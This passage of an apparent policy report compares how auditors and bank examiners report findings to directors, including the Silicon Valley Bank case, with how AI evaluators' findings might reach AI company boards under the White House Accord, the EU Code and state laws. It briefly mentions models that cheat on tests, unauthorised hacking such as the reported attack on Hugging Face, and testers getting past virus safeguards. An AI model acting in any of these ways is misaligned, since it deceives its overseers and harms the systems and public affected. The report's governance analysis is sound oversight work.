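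Soon afterwards, in July 2025, the SEC's chairman pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members Marking Leadership Shift*. Her permanent successor, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 (PCAOB, 2026).

Under Logothetis, the PCAOB has trimmed its organisation and some of its rules. In June it proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In September the PCAOB adopted amendments to its quality control standard, which take effect on 15 December.

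In November the PCAOB approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the plan includes more contact with audit committees. According to Flook, the 2025 budget was about $400 million, so the regulator is shrinking but is not about to disappear.

Two current PCAOB projects could affect what directors hear. Staff are researching how to make auditors' communications more useful to audit committees. They are also working on the standard for illegal acts by clients and considering how to align it with section 10A. The PCAOB set aside an earlier version of that project after the 2024 election. Audit firms had criticised it and some investor advocates had supported it, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities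 for the first time* (2026).

### Evidence on whether the channel works

PCAOB inspectors check whether auditors tell audit committees what they are required to. In one set of inspections under the 2012 standard, inspectors found faults in 36 of 551 audits, or about 7%, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Evaluates Audit Firm Communications With Audit Committees*. Most of the faults were technical, such as failing to document a conversation properly, and none left an audit opinion without enough support. Firms in the six largest global networks had fewer faults than other firms.

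That is a fairly good record, but it mostly shows whether auditors completed the paperwork. An inspector can see from the files that an auditor mentioned a disagreement, but may find it hard to tell whether the auditor made it sound trivial. The PCAOB's *Audit Committee Communications*, a guide for auditors, also warns that PCAOB staff still find "a large number" of deficiencies in this area.

The regulator also interviews directors who chair audit committees, and its staff heard from more than 250 of them in 2025, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Shares Insights From Chats With Audit Committee Chairs* reports that, in an earlier round, about 63% of the committees interviewed had gone beyond what the standard required in discussing with their auditors how accounting or auditing rules apply. This suggests that many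 directors value the conversations, though they have a reason to sound diligent when talking to a regulator.

Some chairs in those interviews also said that auditors typically summarise the regulator's inspection findings for the committee. An audit firm may be summarising criticism of its own work, much as an AI company's staff might summarise an evaluator's criticism of theirs. Reporting directly to directors prevents executives from filtering the auditor's findings, but the auditor can still soften the regulator's findings about its own work.

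These figures don't show that directors who hear from auditors make better decisions or catch more errors. Any such effect would be hard to measure because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, leaving few similar companies for comparison. The auditors' example is therefore better evidence that direct reporting is practical than that it prevents disasters.

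### What carries over to AI evaluation

An AI company could already copy much of AS 1301 into a contract with its evaluator. The contract would require the evaluator to tell a board committee about disagreements, restrictions on its work and lack of time, and to send the committee any important written criticism that went to management. These requirements don't depend on a mature science of testing, and they may be more useful in a young field, because directors need to know how weak a test was to judge its results.

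The rules on hiring auditors would be harder to copy. An audit committee chooses the company's auditor, but OpenAI's management chooses which assessors to invite. The Safety and Security Committee could take over that choice, but its part-time members would need help comparing evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement is partly similar to the audit rule, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer in a full external review.

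Auditors can also appeal to detailed accounting rules when they disagree with management. The rules leave room for judgement, as the bad-debt example shows, but both sides accept them and can often put a dollar figure on their disagreement. METR and Anthropic had no such rules to settle their dispute over Anthropic's research threshold, and no outside body could tell directors how to interpret the threshold. The PCAOB's planned guidance on AI won't fill this gap, because it concerns how companies and auditors use AI in financial reporting and audits, not whether the models are safe.

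Directors who know little about accounting can rely partly on the profession's licences and inspections to judge whether an auditor is competent. An audit firm must register with the PCAOB, which can inspect its work and bar it from auditing listed companies. AI evaluators have no equivalent regulator, so a director at an AI company would have to judge an evaluator's competence herself or rely on the executives the evaluator had criticised.

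Investors can sue an auditor who approves false accounts, so an auditor who stays silent about a problem risks being sued. An AI evaluator faces more legal risk from speaking than from staying silent, because disclosing confidential information could breach its contract. Section 10A protects auditors from private lawsuits over their reports to the SEC, but it doesn't protect AI evaluators.

The biggest difference between financial auditors and AI evaluators is probably that a listed company needs its auditor in order to file audited accounts every year. An auditor who refuses to sign can cause an immediate crisis. In the United States, no general rule requires an AI company to get an evaluator's signature before it releases a model, so a company that lost its evaluator could still launch the same day unless its board required a signature.

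Because accounts are yearly, auditors and directors also know months ahead when the audit will finish and when the committee needs to meet. AI companies release models at irregular intervals and may change them until shortly before launch, so a yearly report would often arrive too late. The auditors' rules for urgent matters would suit AI evaluation better than the annual cycle. An evaluator could tell the committee's chair about a serious finding immediately, and tell the other members before they consider the release.

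## How bank examiners deliver findings to directors

US bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't choose them, dismiss them or edit their reports. They inspect the bank's finances and management and send their findings to its directors, even if the executives dispute the findings.

Three federal agencies share bank supervision. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises bank holding companies and some state banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state banks.

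### From fieldwork to the boardroom

During fieldwork, examiners read loan files and internal reports and question staff. They then tell management what they found at an exit meeting, so managers can correct mistakes before the written report. Federal Reserve guidance for smaller institutions requires examiners to record who attended, which findings and preliminary ratings they discussed, and how management responded. If the conclusions change in the final report, examiners must explain the differences to the bank and record that conversation too, so there is a record when a manager persuades an examiner to drop a criticism.

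The written report generally goes to the board or a senior committee of directors, such as the risk committee. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* (2013), directors normally tell management to fix the problems, and they approve its plans where necessary. They must also tell the Fed in writing what the bank has done or will do. Examiners check the fixes, record their reasons for closing a finding, and write to the bank with the results.

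Examiners may also meet the board in person, which the OCC normally does at least once in each examination cycle. Reports from the OCC and the FDIC have traditionally included a page that directors sign to confirm they have read the report. A director who has signed can't easily claim later that she wasn't told of the findings, though her signature doesn't prove that she understood them.

A bank can appeal a finding, and the Fed has an ombudsman who helps with complaints of retaliation by examiners. Executives can't keep a finding from the board while they contest it.

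### Matters requiring attention

The Fed has two grades of finding. A "matter requiring attention" (MRA) is an important problem that the bank must fix within a reasonable time. A "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA) is more urgent. According to the Federal Reserve, the urgent grade covers:

- problems that could pose a significant risk to the bank's safety and soundness
- significant violations of law
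- repeated criticisms that have become more important because the bank neglected them
- problems that could cause consumers significant harm

Examiners must set a deadline for both Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs) and Matters Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIAs). They also introduce each with a standard sentence, which for an MRIA tells the board or the bank that it "is required to immediately" take a specified action. If the bank is slow to fix an MRA, examiners can upgrade it to an MRIA. Large banks also get an annual report that collects the significant open findings, so directors can see which problems have lingered.

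The OCC has a single grade of finding, the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a term it has used for decades. Its 1951 instructions already called the examiner's comments on such matters one of the most important parts of the report. The FDIC called its version "matters requiring board attention" until a 2026 rule changed the name to MRA, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Directors should still see these findings under the new name. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC describe MRAs as concerns serious enough to require presentation to the board and say that a bank must correct them.

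If an AI company had a supervisor like the Fed, the fictional finding that testers got past a model's virus safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts would probably be a Matter Requiring Immediate Attention. The directors would receive it with a deadline. Management could still call the test unrealistic, but it would have to convince the examiners, who decide when to close the finding.

### Why the reports are secret but open to directors

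Examination reports are confidential partly because depositors who read bad news about a bank can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Confidentiality may also make banks franker with examiners, and it protects the private customer information in loan files.

A May 2022 letter to the directors of Silicon Valley Bank shows how examiners' findings are kept confidential. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's bank regulator, CDFPI (2023), made the letter public after the bank failed. A notice in the letter says that it belongs to the Fed, that it is for the confidential use of directors and management, and that anyone who discloses it without permission may face criminal penalties. The notice also says that each director "should become fully informed" about the letter's contents.

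A similar sentence in an AI evaluator's contract would make clear that directors may read the findings, without letting anything reach the public.

But secrecy kept depositors and investors from pressing Silicon Valley Bank to fix the problems its supervisors had found. If the directors did too little, only the supervisors could make them do more.

### How much should go to the board

In 2013 the Fed told examiners to stop using "observations", the mildest of its three categories of findings, so that directors could focus on deficiencies. That left matters requiring attention (MRAs) and matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs). Banking Exchange's *Reconsidering regulatory warnings* explains that boards still had to review and sign off on management's response to every MRA and MRIA, and that a large bank could have 100 or more open at once. The Fed acknowledged that this was "almost surely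 distracting" directors from other work.

The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) called for examiners to send most findings to senior management for correction. They would direct a finding to the board only if it concerned the bank's governance or if senior management had failed to act properly. Directors would still have to hold senior management accountable for correcting the rest.

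This is a reasonable division of work, since a board can do little to help fix a faulty password system. But someone has to check that management fixes it. Bank examiners do this when they return, so they can take a neglected finding to the board later.

In February 2021 the Fed adopted guidance on board effectiveness for holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed wanted directors to focus on their core responsibilities, which include setting strategy and the bank's appetite for risk, holding senior management accountable, and supporting independent risk managers and internal auditors. It also expects directors to tell management what information they need, instead of just reading what they are given.

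The Fed doesn't seem to have adopted the 2017 proposal to send most findings only to management. Its 2013 instructions were still in force in April 2026, when officials planned to amend them. The May 2022 letter to Silicon Valley Bank, written after the new guidance, went to the directors. It assigned one of its three findings to the board to fix, one to management and one to internal audit. This approach gets much of the benefit of the proposal while still letting directors see every finding.

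### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

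Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The Federal Reserve's list of the findings shows that 12 were graded urgent and that the oldest dated from June 2019. More than a third concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Six concerned liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and only one was mainly about interest rates.

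During an examination of governance in early 2022, the Fed's lead examiner met the incoming board chair and said that the board had failed to establish appropriate risk management and lacked experience of large banks. The examiner also said that internal audit coverage was inadequate. Supervisors discussed the findings with the board and internal audit on 23 May, four days before they discussed them with management.

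The letter that followed on 31 May contained three MRIAs, covering the board, risk management and internal audit. Supervisors told the directors they had not sufficiently challenged management about the risk information it gave them. The board's risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other executives present. The risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge how well the chief risk officer and chief auditor were doing. Internal audit wasn't giving the audit committee enough information, and the committee had not said what it needed.

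Supervisors gave the board until 31 August to produce a plan for overseeing management, including private meetings with the heads of risk and audit. They wanted directors to hear "candid assessments" from people other than the chief executive.

### Why the warnings did not save the bank

The letter had some effect. The bank hired risk officers with experience of large banks, and in December it appointed a new chief risk officer to replace the one who left in April. But the letter mostly required plans and reviews, so the directors could have met every deadline while the bank still owned the securities that led to its failure.

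In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors found weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest rate risk. At first they raised these only as written advisories or spoken observations, which did not require the bank to act. They did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

The supervisors' ratings also undercut their findings. They rated SVB's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 while criticising its risk management. In May 2021 they rated its liquidity "strong", then issued six findings about liquidity six months later. A director who read about serious problems under a good overall grade could easily conclude that the problems were routine.

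Management's updates to the board were no better, and did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022. SVB had also breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 management dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank. This left the risk itself unchanged, but directors who watched only the limit would have seen an improvement.

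The Fed also blamed the directors for putting short-term profits ahead of managing risk and often treating the findings as a compliance exercise. Executives' pay depended on earnings and share returns, not on measures of risk. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the April 2023 review, notes that supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action after the May letter. Such an action might have limited the bank's risk-taking, required more reporting to the board or brought in an outside firm for an independent review. Instead, supervisors downgraded the bank in August and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix its problems. They had spent more than seven months on the draft when the bank failed, and had not yet delivered it.

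Supervisory staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not support it. The directors learned from this that supervisors might not take action they had threatened.

The Fed was reviewing its own supervision, so it may have judged some of its decisions too kindly. But its review is unflattering, and the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that management had pursued growth without adequate controls.

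People still disagree about how much blame supervisors deserve, and for what. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered a new review by an outside firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says its purpose is to identify the shortcomings in supervision, not to assign blame. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators worried that the review might shift blame away from the deregulation Bowman had voted for. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* that Bowman thought the early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors.

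### What examiners may raise since 2025

All three agencies have recently narrowed what examiners may put in a formal finding. The OCC and the FDIC did this through a joint rule issued on 27 August 2026. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Fed instead adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Guidance is easier to reverse, because changing a rule normally requires notice and public comment.

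Under the joint rule, examiners can issue an MRA if a practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and meets one of these conditions:

- It could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the bank's financial condition if it continued, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions.
- It could reasonably be expected, under the same conditions, to create a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits.
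- It has already done material harm to the bank's financial condition.

Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations.

The Fed set out its own test in an April 2026 memo to staff, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), which updated principles from October 2025. Under the memo, a finding about a bank's safety needs "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, unless such harm has already happened. Guynn and Williams also planned to bring back the observations that the Fed had abolished in 2013. If a bank discovers a serious problem itself and promptly starts fixing it, examiners will normally make an observation instead of a formal finding.

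Observations are non-binding. They may encourage banks to admit problems early, but SVB's supervisors had used much the same gentle method for its interest rate risk.

Some of the Fed's changes should make findings more useful to directors. Examiners must describe a problem specifically enough that a typical bank employee would know what is wrong and what it would look like once fixed. The written report should not differ materially from what examiners said at the final exit meeting. When the Fed compares several banks, it should show each of them the comparison in confidence. METR avoided comparing AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, but sharing comparisons privately, as the Fed does, could give the companies' directors that information without a public ranking.

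The Fed has also made findings easier to close. Examiners should normally accept internal audit's confirmation that the bank has fixed a problem, unless they have judged internal audit inadequate. They should no longer wait to see whether the fix lasts, but must issue a new finding if it doesn't. At SVB, supervisors did not formally declare internal audit ineffective until May 2022, so this rule, had it applied then, could have let a weak audit team close findings for years.

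The Federal Reserve posted a further update to the principles on 24 September 2026. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that the OCC has published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, so directors can look up what an MRA is supposed to mean.

### Whether the new standards would have caught SVB

Critics of the OCC and FDIC rule argued that it would stop examiners from raising problems early, because poor policies and controls can signal financial trouble to come. The agencies answered that this didn't match their experience, and that examiners using their standard could have caught the risks that brought down SVB. During 2022, they said, examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued an MRA to a bank vulnerable to one.

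They are probably right about interest rates. A shorter list of findings might also have drawn the directors' attention to the bank's securities, instead of leaving one finding about interest rates among 30 others.

The findings about SVB's governance are harder to fit into the new standards. In August 2022, supervisors agreed that the bank's safety and soundness did not appear threatened, because its finances still looked satisfactory. Under the Fed's 2026 test, they might have struggled to justify an MRIA telling directors they weren't challenging management. Yet that finding helped explain why the bank had let the other problems build up.

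Some commenters wanted the OCC and the FDIC to make examiners support findings with quantified evidence, which would have made warnings harder to issue. The agencies declined because they said this would give "a false sense of precision". Examiners need objective facts and sound reasoning instead. The Fed's April memo does tell staff to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates need only be plausible.

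AI evaluators would struggle to make even a plausible estimate, since they have no long record of past disasters to work from. A test based on financial condition would also suit AI badly, because a model that helped someone make a virus could do enormous damage to the public before it hurt the company's finances.

### Skilled-person reviews in the UK

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority or Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a bank from a "skilled person", often an accountancy, law or consulting firm, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator decides what the review will cover, and either approves the bank's choice of reviewer or appoints one itself. The bank pays in both cases.

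The reviewer reports to the regulator, although the bank normally sees the findings too and can correct factual errors. If the bank appoints the reviewer, its contract must allow the reviewer to cooperate with the regulator and report serious problems to it. The bank must also waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this.

A skilled-person review is the closest banking equivalent of an outside AI evaluation, because a private firm does the work and the bank pays for it. The reviewer may soften its report in the hope of winning other business from the bank. But it also wants the regulator to approve it for future reviews, so it has a reason to be frank that most AI evaluators lack.

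This arrangement guarantees that the regulator gets the report, but some directors may not read it. Because the regulator can then question the board about the findings, an executive who kept them from directors would be taking a considerable risk.

### A duty to reply and a power to punish

A bank's directors have to take examiners' findings seriously because the agencies can take enforcement action. They can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance, which few banks could survive. The agencies can also fine directors personally, and for some reckless practices the statute allows fines of up to $25,000 a day before adjustments for inflation.

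The 2026 rule makes it a little harder for the OCC and the FDIC to punish a bank over a finding. Banks must still correct an MRA, but failing to do so isn't by itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To punish a bank for an unsafe or unsound practice, the agencies must show that the practice is likely to cause material financial harm or has already done so.

SVB's directors received the May 2022 findings in writing, with deadlines and a duty to reply. In response, the bank hired people and wrote plans, but it didn't reduce its risks fast enough, and supervisors held back stronger measures that might have made it do so. Delivering findings to directors seems to work best when they must reply and believe the supervisor will act if the reply is poor.

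CAISI, AISI and private evaluators have no such powers over AI companies. An evaluator's contract could copy the Fed's deadlines and require a written reply from directors. But if the directors missed the deadline, the evaluator could do little except complain to them again or, if the contract allowed it, tell the public.

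## What pledges and laws now require

Unlike bank examiners, AI evaluators can't make a company's directors reply to them. But on 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for a committee of independent directors to receive reports from external auditors and evaluators.

The Accord is voluntary. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require companies to inform governments and the public, not their own directors.

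### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump signed it, as did the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

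1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
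4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports. It also makes sure that the company fixes the problems that come up.

This resembles the three lines model, with an outsider added. But the internal team both checks the controls and has to see that problems get fixed, so it may be slow to report that a repair it has just supervised failed.

The external auditor's task is also narrower than it may sound. Suppose a company designed its virus safeguards to stop casual misuse and accepted that skilled attackers would sometimes get through. If testers got past the safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts, an auditor could still conclude that the safeguards were working as intended, while an evaluator asked whether they were good enough might advise against release. Directors who receive only the auditor's answer could mistake it for approval of the model.

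### Whether the committee receives outside reports

Some summaries of the Accord omit the part most relevant to this report. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a board-level committee that would review "internal progress reports on company controls". By that description, directors would hear only from the company's own staff.

The text is broader. As the Free Press Journal quotes it, the committee hears from the staff who run the controls and receives reports from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". The Associated Press likewise reported that the committee would evaluate reports from internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

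The six companies have pledged that outside findings will reach directors, but not that the findings will arrive complete or that the auditor will deliver them. An executive could forward the auditor's report with a covering note that disputes it, or perhaps send management's own summary and call it the auditor's report. Sending a summary would stretch the pledge's wording, but people outside the company would be unlikely to notice.

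### The deadlines announced in December

The Accord had no dates. The administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, to follow it up. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the SEC and so knows how audit committees work.

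On 3 December the task force met representatives of the companies, with SpaceX attending as xAI's owner, and they agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments for each company:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety
- by 31 December 2026, hire an external auditor
- by 31 December 2026, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls
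- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- by 31 January 2027, aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is complying

The last commitment is the weakest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to have the committee meet. The meeting is about the company's compliance with the Accord, which directors could cover by confirming that the team exists and the auditor has a contract, without discussing any findings.

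The committee may have no finding to discuss when it meets. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December gives it a month before that meeting, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. METR took 52 days to review one section of an Anthropic risk report, even though it already knew the company. The auditor would also be checking controls whose minimum standards aren't due until 31 January. The directors could still use an early meeting to decide what they want the auditor to examine and when they expect a report.

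### What the Accord leaves undefined

The Accord leaves each company to "partner with" an auditor and doesn't specify who at the company chooses the auditor. A listed company's audit committee must choose its financial auditor, but AI executives who signed the Accord can apparently choose the Accord auditor themselves.

The Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be the auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, omissions that Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules, but her examples are hard to dismiss. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that readers mistake for approval of the whole system. An evaluator could also assess controls that it helped design.

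Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and undergo independent review themselves. She also argues that audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers would approach them, and assurance professionals, who are better at judging governance and evidence. An accounting firm might catch executives withholding a report from the board but overlook a model that cheats on its tests, while Apollo Research might do the reverse.

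The Accord, as published, gives the auditor no right to meet directors without executives present. Supervisors criticised Silicon Valley Bank because its risk committee had never met the chief risk officer alone. An AI company's committee could likewise never meet its external auditor alone and still comply with the Accord.

It's also unclear what would happen if the auditor reported a serious problem and nobody fixed it. The committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes problems, which is more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own rules require of directors when an outsider reports one. But the committee has no deadline, and the auditor has no one to appeal to if the directors do nothing. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". When Trump named the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission,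 which often pursues companies that break their public promises.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could still fill these gaps. The Accord also leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

### How the signatories have responded

Executives signed the pledge, but its fourth layer is a promise about what their boards will do. A chief executive's signature doesn't oblige directors to form a committee, though a board would probably go along with a public promise to the president.

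OpenAI has done the most, judging by what is public. It presents its November pilot as honouring the Accord, and the findings of one assessor in the pilot, Transluce, should reach a committee of directors. On the day Brockman signed, Sam Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI was "pacing our progress" and sometimes chose not to train a model.

Amodei was the most cautious of the executives who spoke. He said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". That was an odd way to describe an agreement he had just signed, but it was fair because the Accord leaves much undecided. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can commission external reviews, but it is outside the board. Read literally, the Accord requires Anthropic to give that job to a committee of directors as well.

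Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also stressed "robust internal controls". Huang said that innovation and safety did not conflict. Neither executive was talking about directors. Meta and Nvidia could give the work to their audit committees, whose members already have to be independent. But those members are chosen for their knowledge of accounting and may not be the best people to judge a biology test.

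Google and SpaceX joined the December meeting and accepted the same dates as the others. Neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Duball quoted Pichai or Musk.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they pledged. That is less true of the fourth layer, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules don't promise that directors will receive an outsider's own report.

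### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly meaning that it could cause large-scale harm because of its capabilities, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which sets out one way to show compliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

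Under the safety and security chapter, companies must test a model themselves and, with two exceptions, also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

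The company describes its assessment in a Model Report, which goes to the Commission's AI Office around the time of launch. The company must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must justify that. The AI Office is therefore more likely than the company's directors to receive an evaluator's own report.

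The Code requires companies to make someone responsible for overseeing systemic risk at the level of the "management body in its supervisory function", which at a US company means the board, or of another suitable independent body, such as a risk or audit committee. Someone must also assure that body that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. This assurance must include internal work and, "as appropriate", external work.

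This does not quite require outside findings to reach directors. A head of internal audit could tell the risk committee that the company's testing process was sound and that outsiders had taken part, without mentioning that those outsiders had advised against release. Assurance about a process also differs from a finding about a model, because the company could follow its process perfectly and still learn from an evaluator that the model was dangerous.

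The AI Act's penalties are much larger than those in any US state law described here. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable gave the Commission this power from August 2026. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act doesn't require the findings to go to directors, but executives would struggle to hide an official investigation that could lead to such a large fine.

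### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law as an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

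A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. It has to describe its practice, but it doesn't have to use an outside evaluator. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

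None of these documents has to go to the board. SB 53 mentions directors only in its whistleblower protections. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give an employee who reports a concern monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

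An outside finding can reach directors through this channel if an employee reports it. Suppose an evaluator tells OpenAI's staff that a safeguard has failed, and an executive decides not to act. An employee on the evaluation team who believes the failure creates a specific and substantial danger to the public could report it anonymously. The company would then have to tell the directors within about three months, and the executive could not lawfully keep the report from them.

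That is a real protection, but a poor substitute for a report from the evaluator:

- The evaluator can't use the channel, because it covers only employees.
- The employee may not know about the finding, or may be too afraid to report it.
- Three months is a long time when a model is about to launch.
- Directors must receive the disclosure, but they don't have to reply to it.

Several of these limits would be easy to remove. If California extended the channel to contracted evaluators, the company would also have to report their concerns to directors every quarter. The legislature could require faster reporting for urgent concerns.

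California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. Those penalties don't apply to a failure to give directors the quarterly report, which the Labor Code requires. Employees can sue over violations of the whistleblower rules and recover their legal fees, but an anonymous employee may never find out whether the directors received the report.

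Private plaintiffs can also rely on other laws. Duball cites a Wired report that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face, under a California law against unauthorised access to computers. The case could reveal what outsiders had told the company, but it would be a slow way for directors to find out.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. As in California, developers owe these duties to the state and the public, and none of the duties requires them to show an outside evaluator's findings to the board.

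The three-day deadline for reporting incidents to the state might help directors indirectly, since an executive would be unwise to let the board hear about an incident later from the news. But an evaluator's finding usually isn't an incident. If an evaluator discovers that someone could get past a safeguard, nothing has gone wrong yet, so the company may have nothing to report.

Illinois goes further on outside review. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Starting in 2028, large developers covered by the law must undergo these audits regardless of what happens to the Accord.

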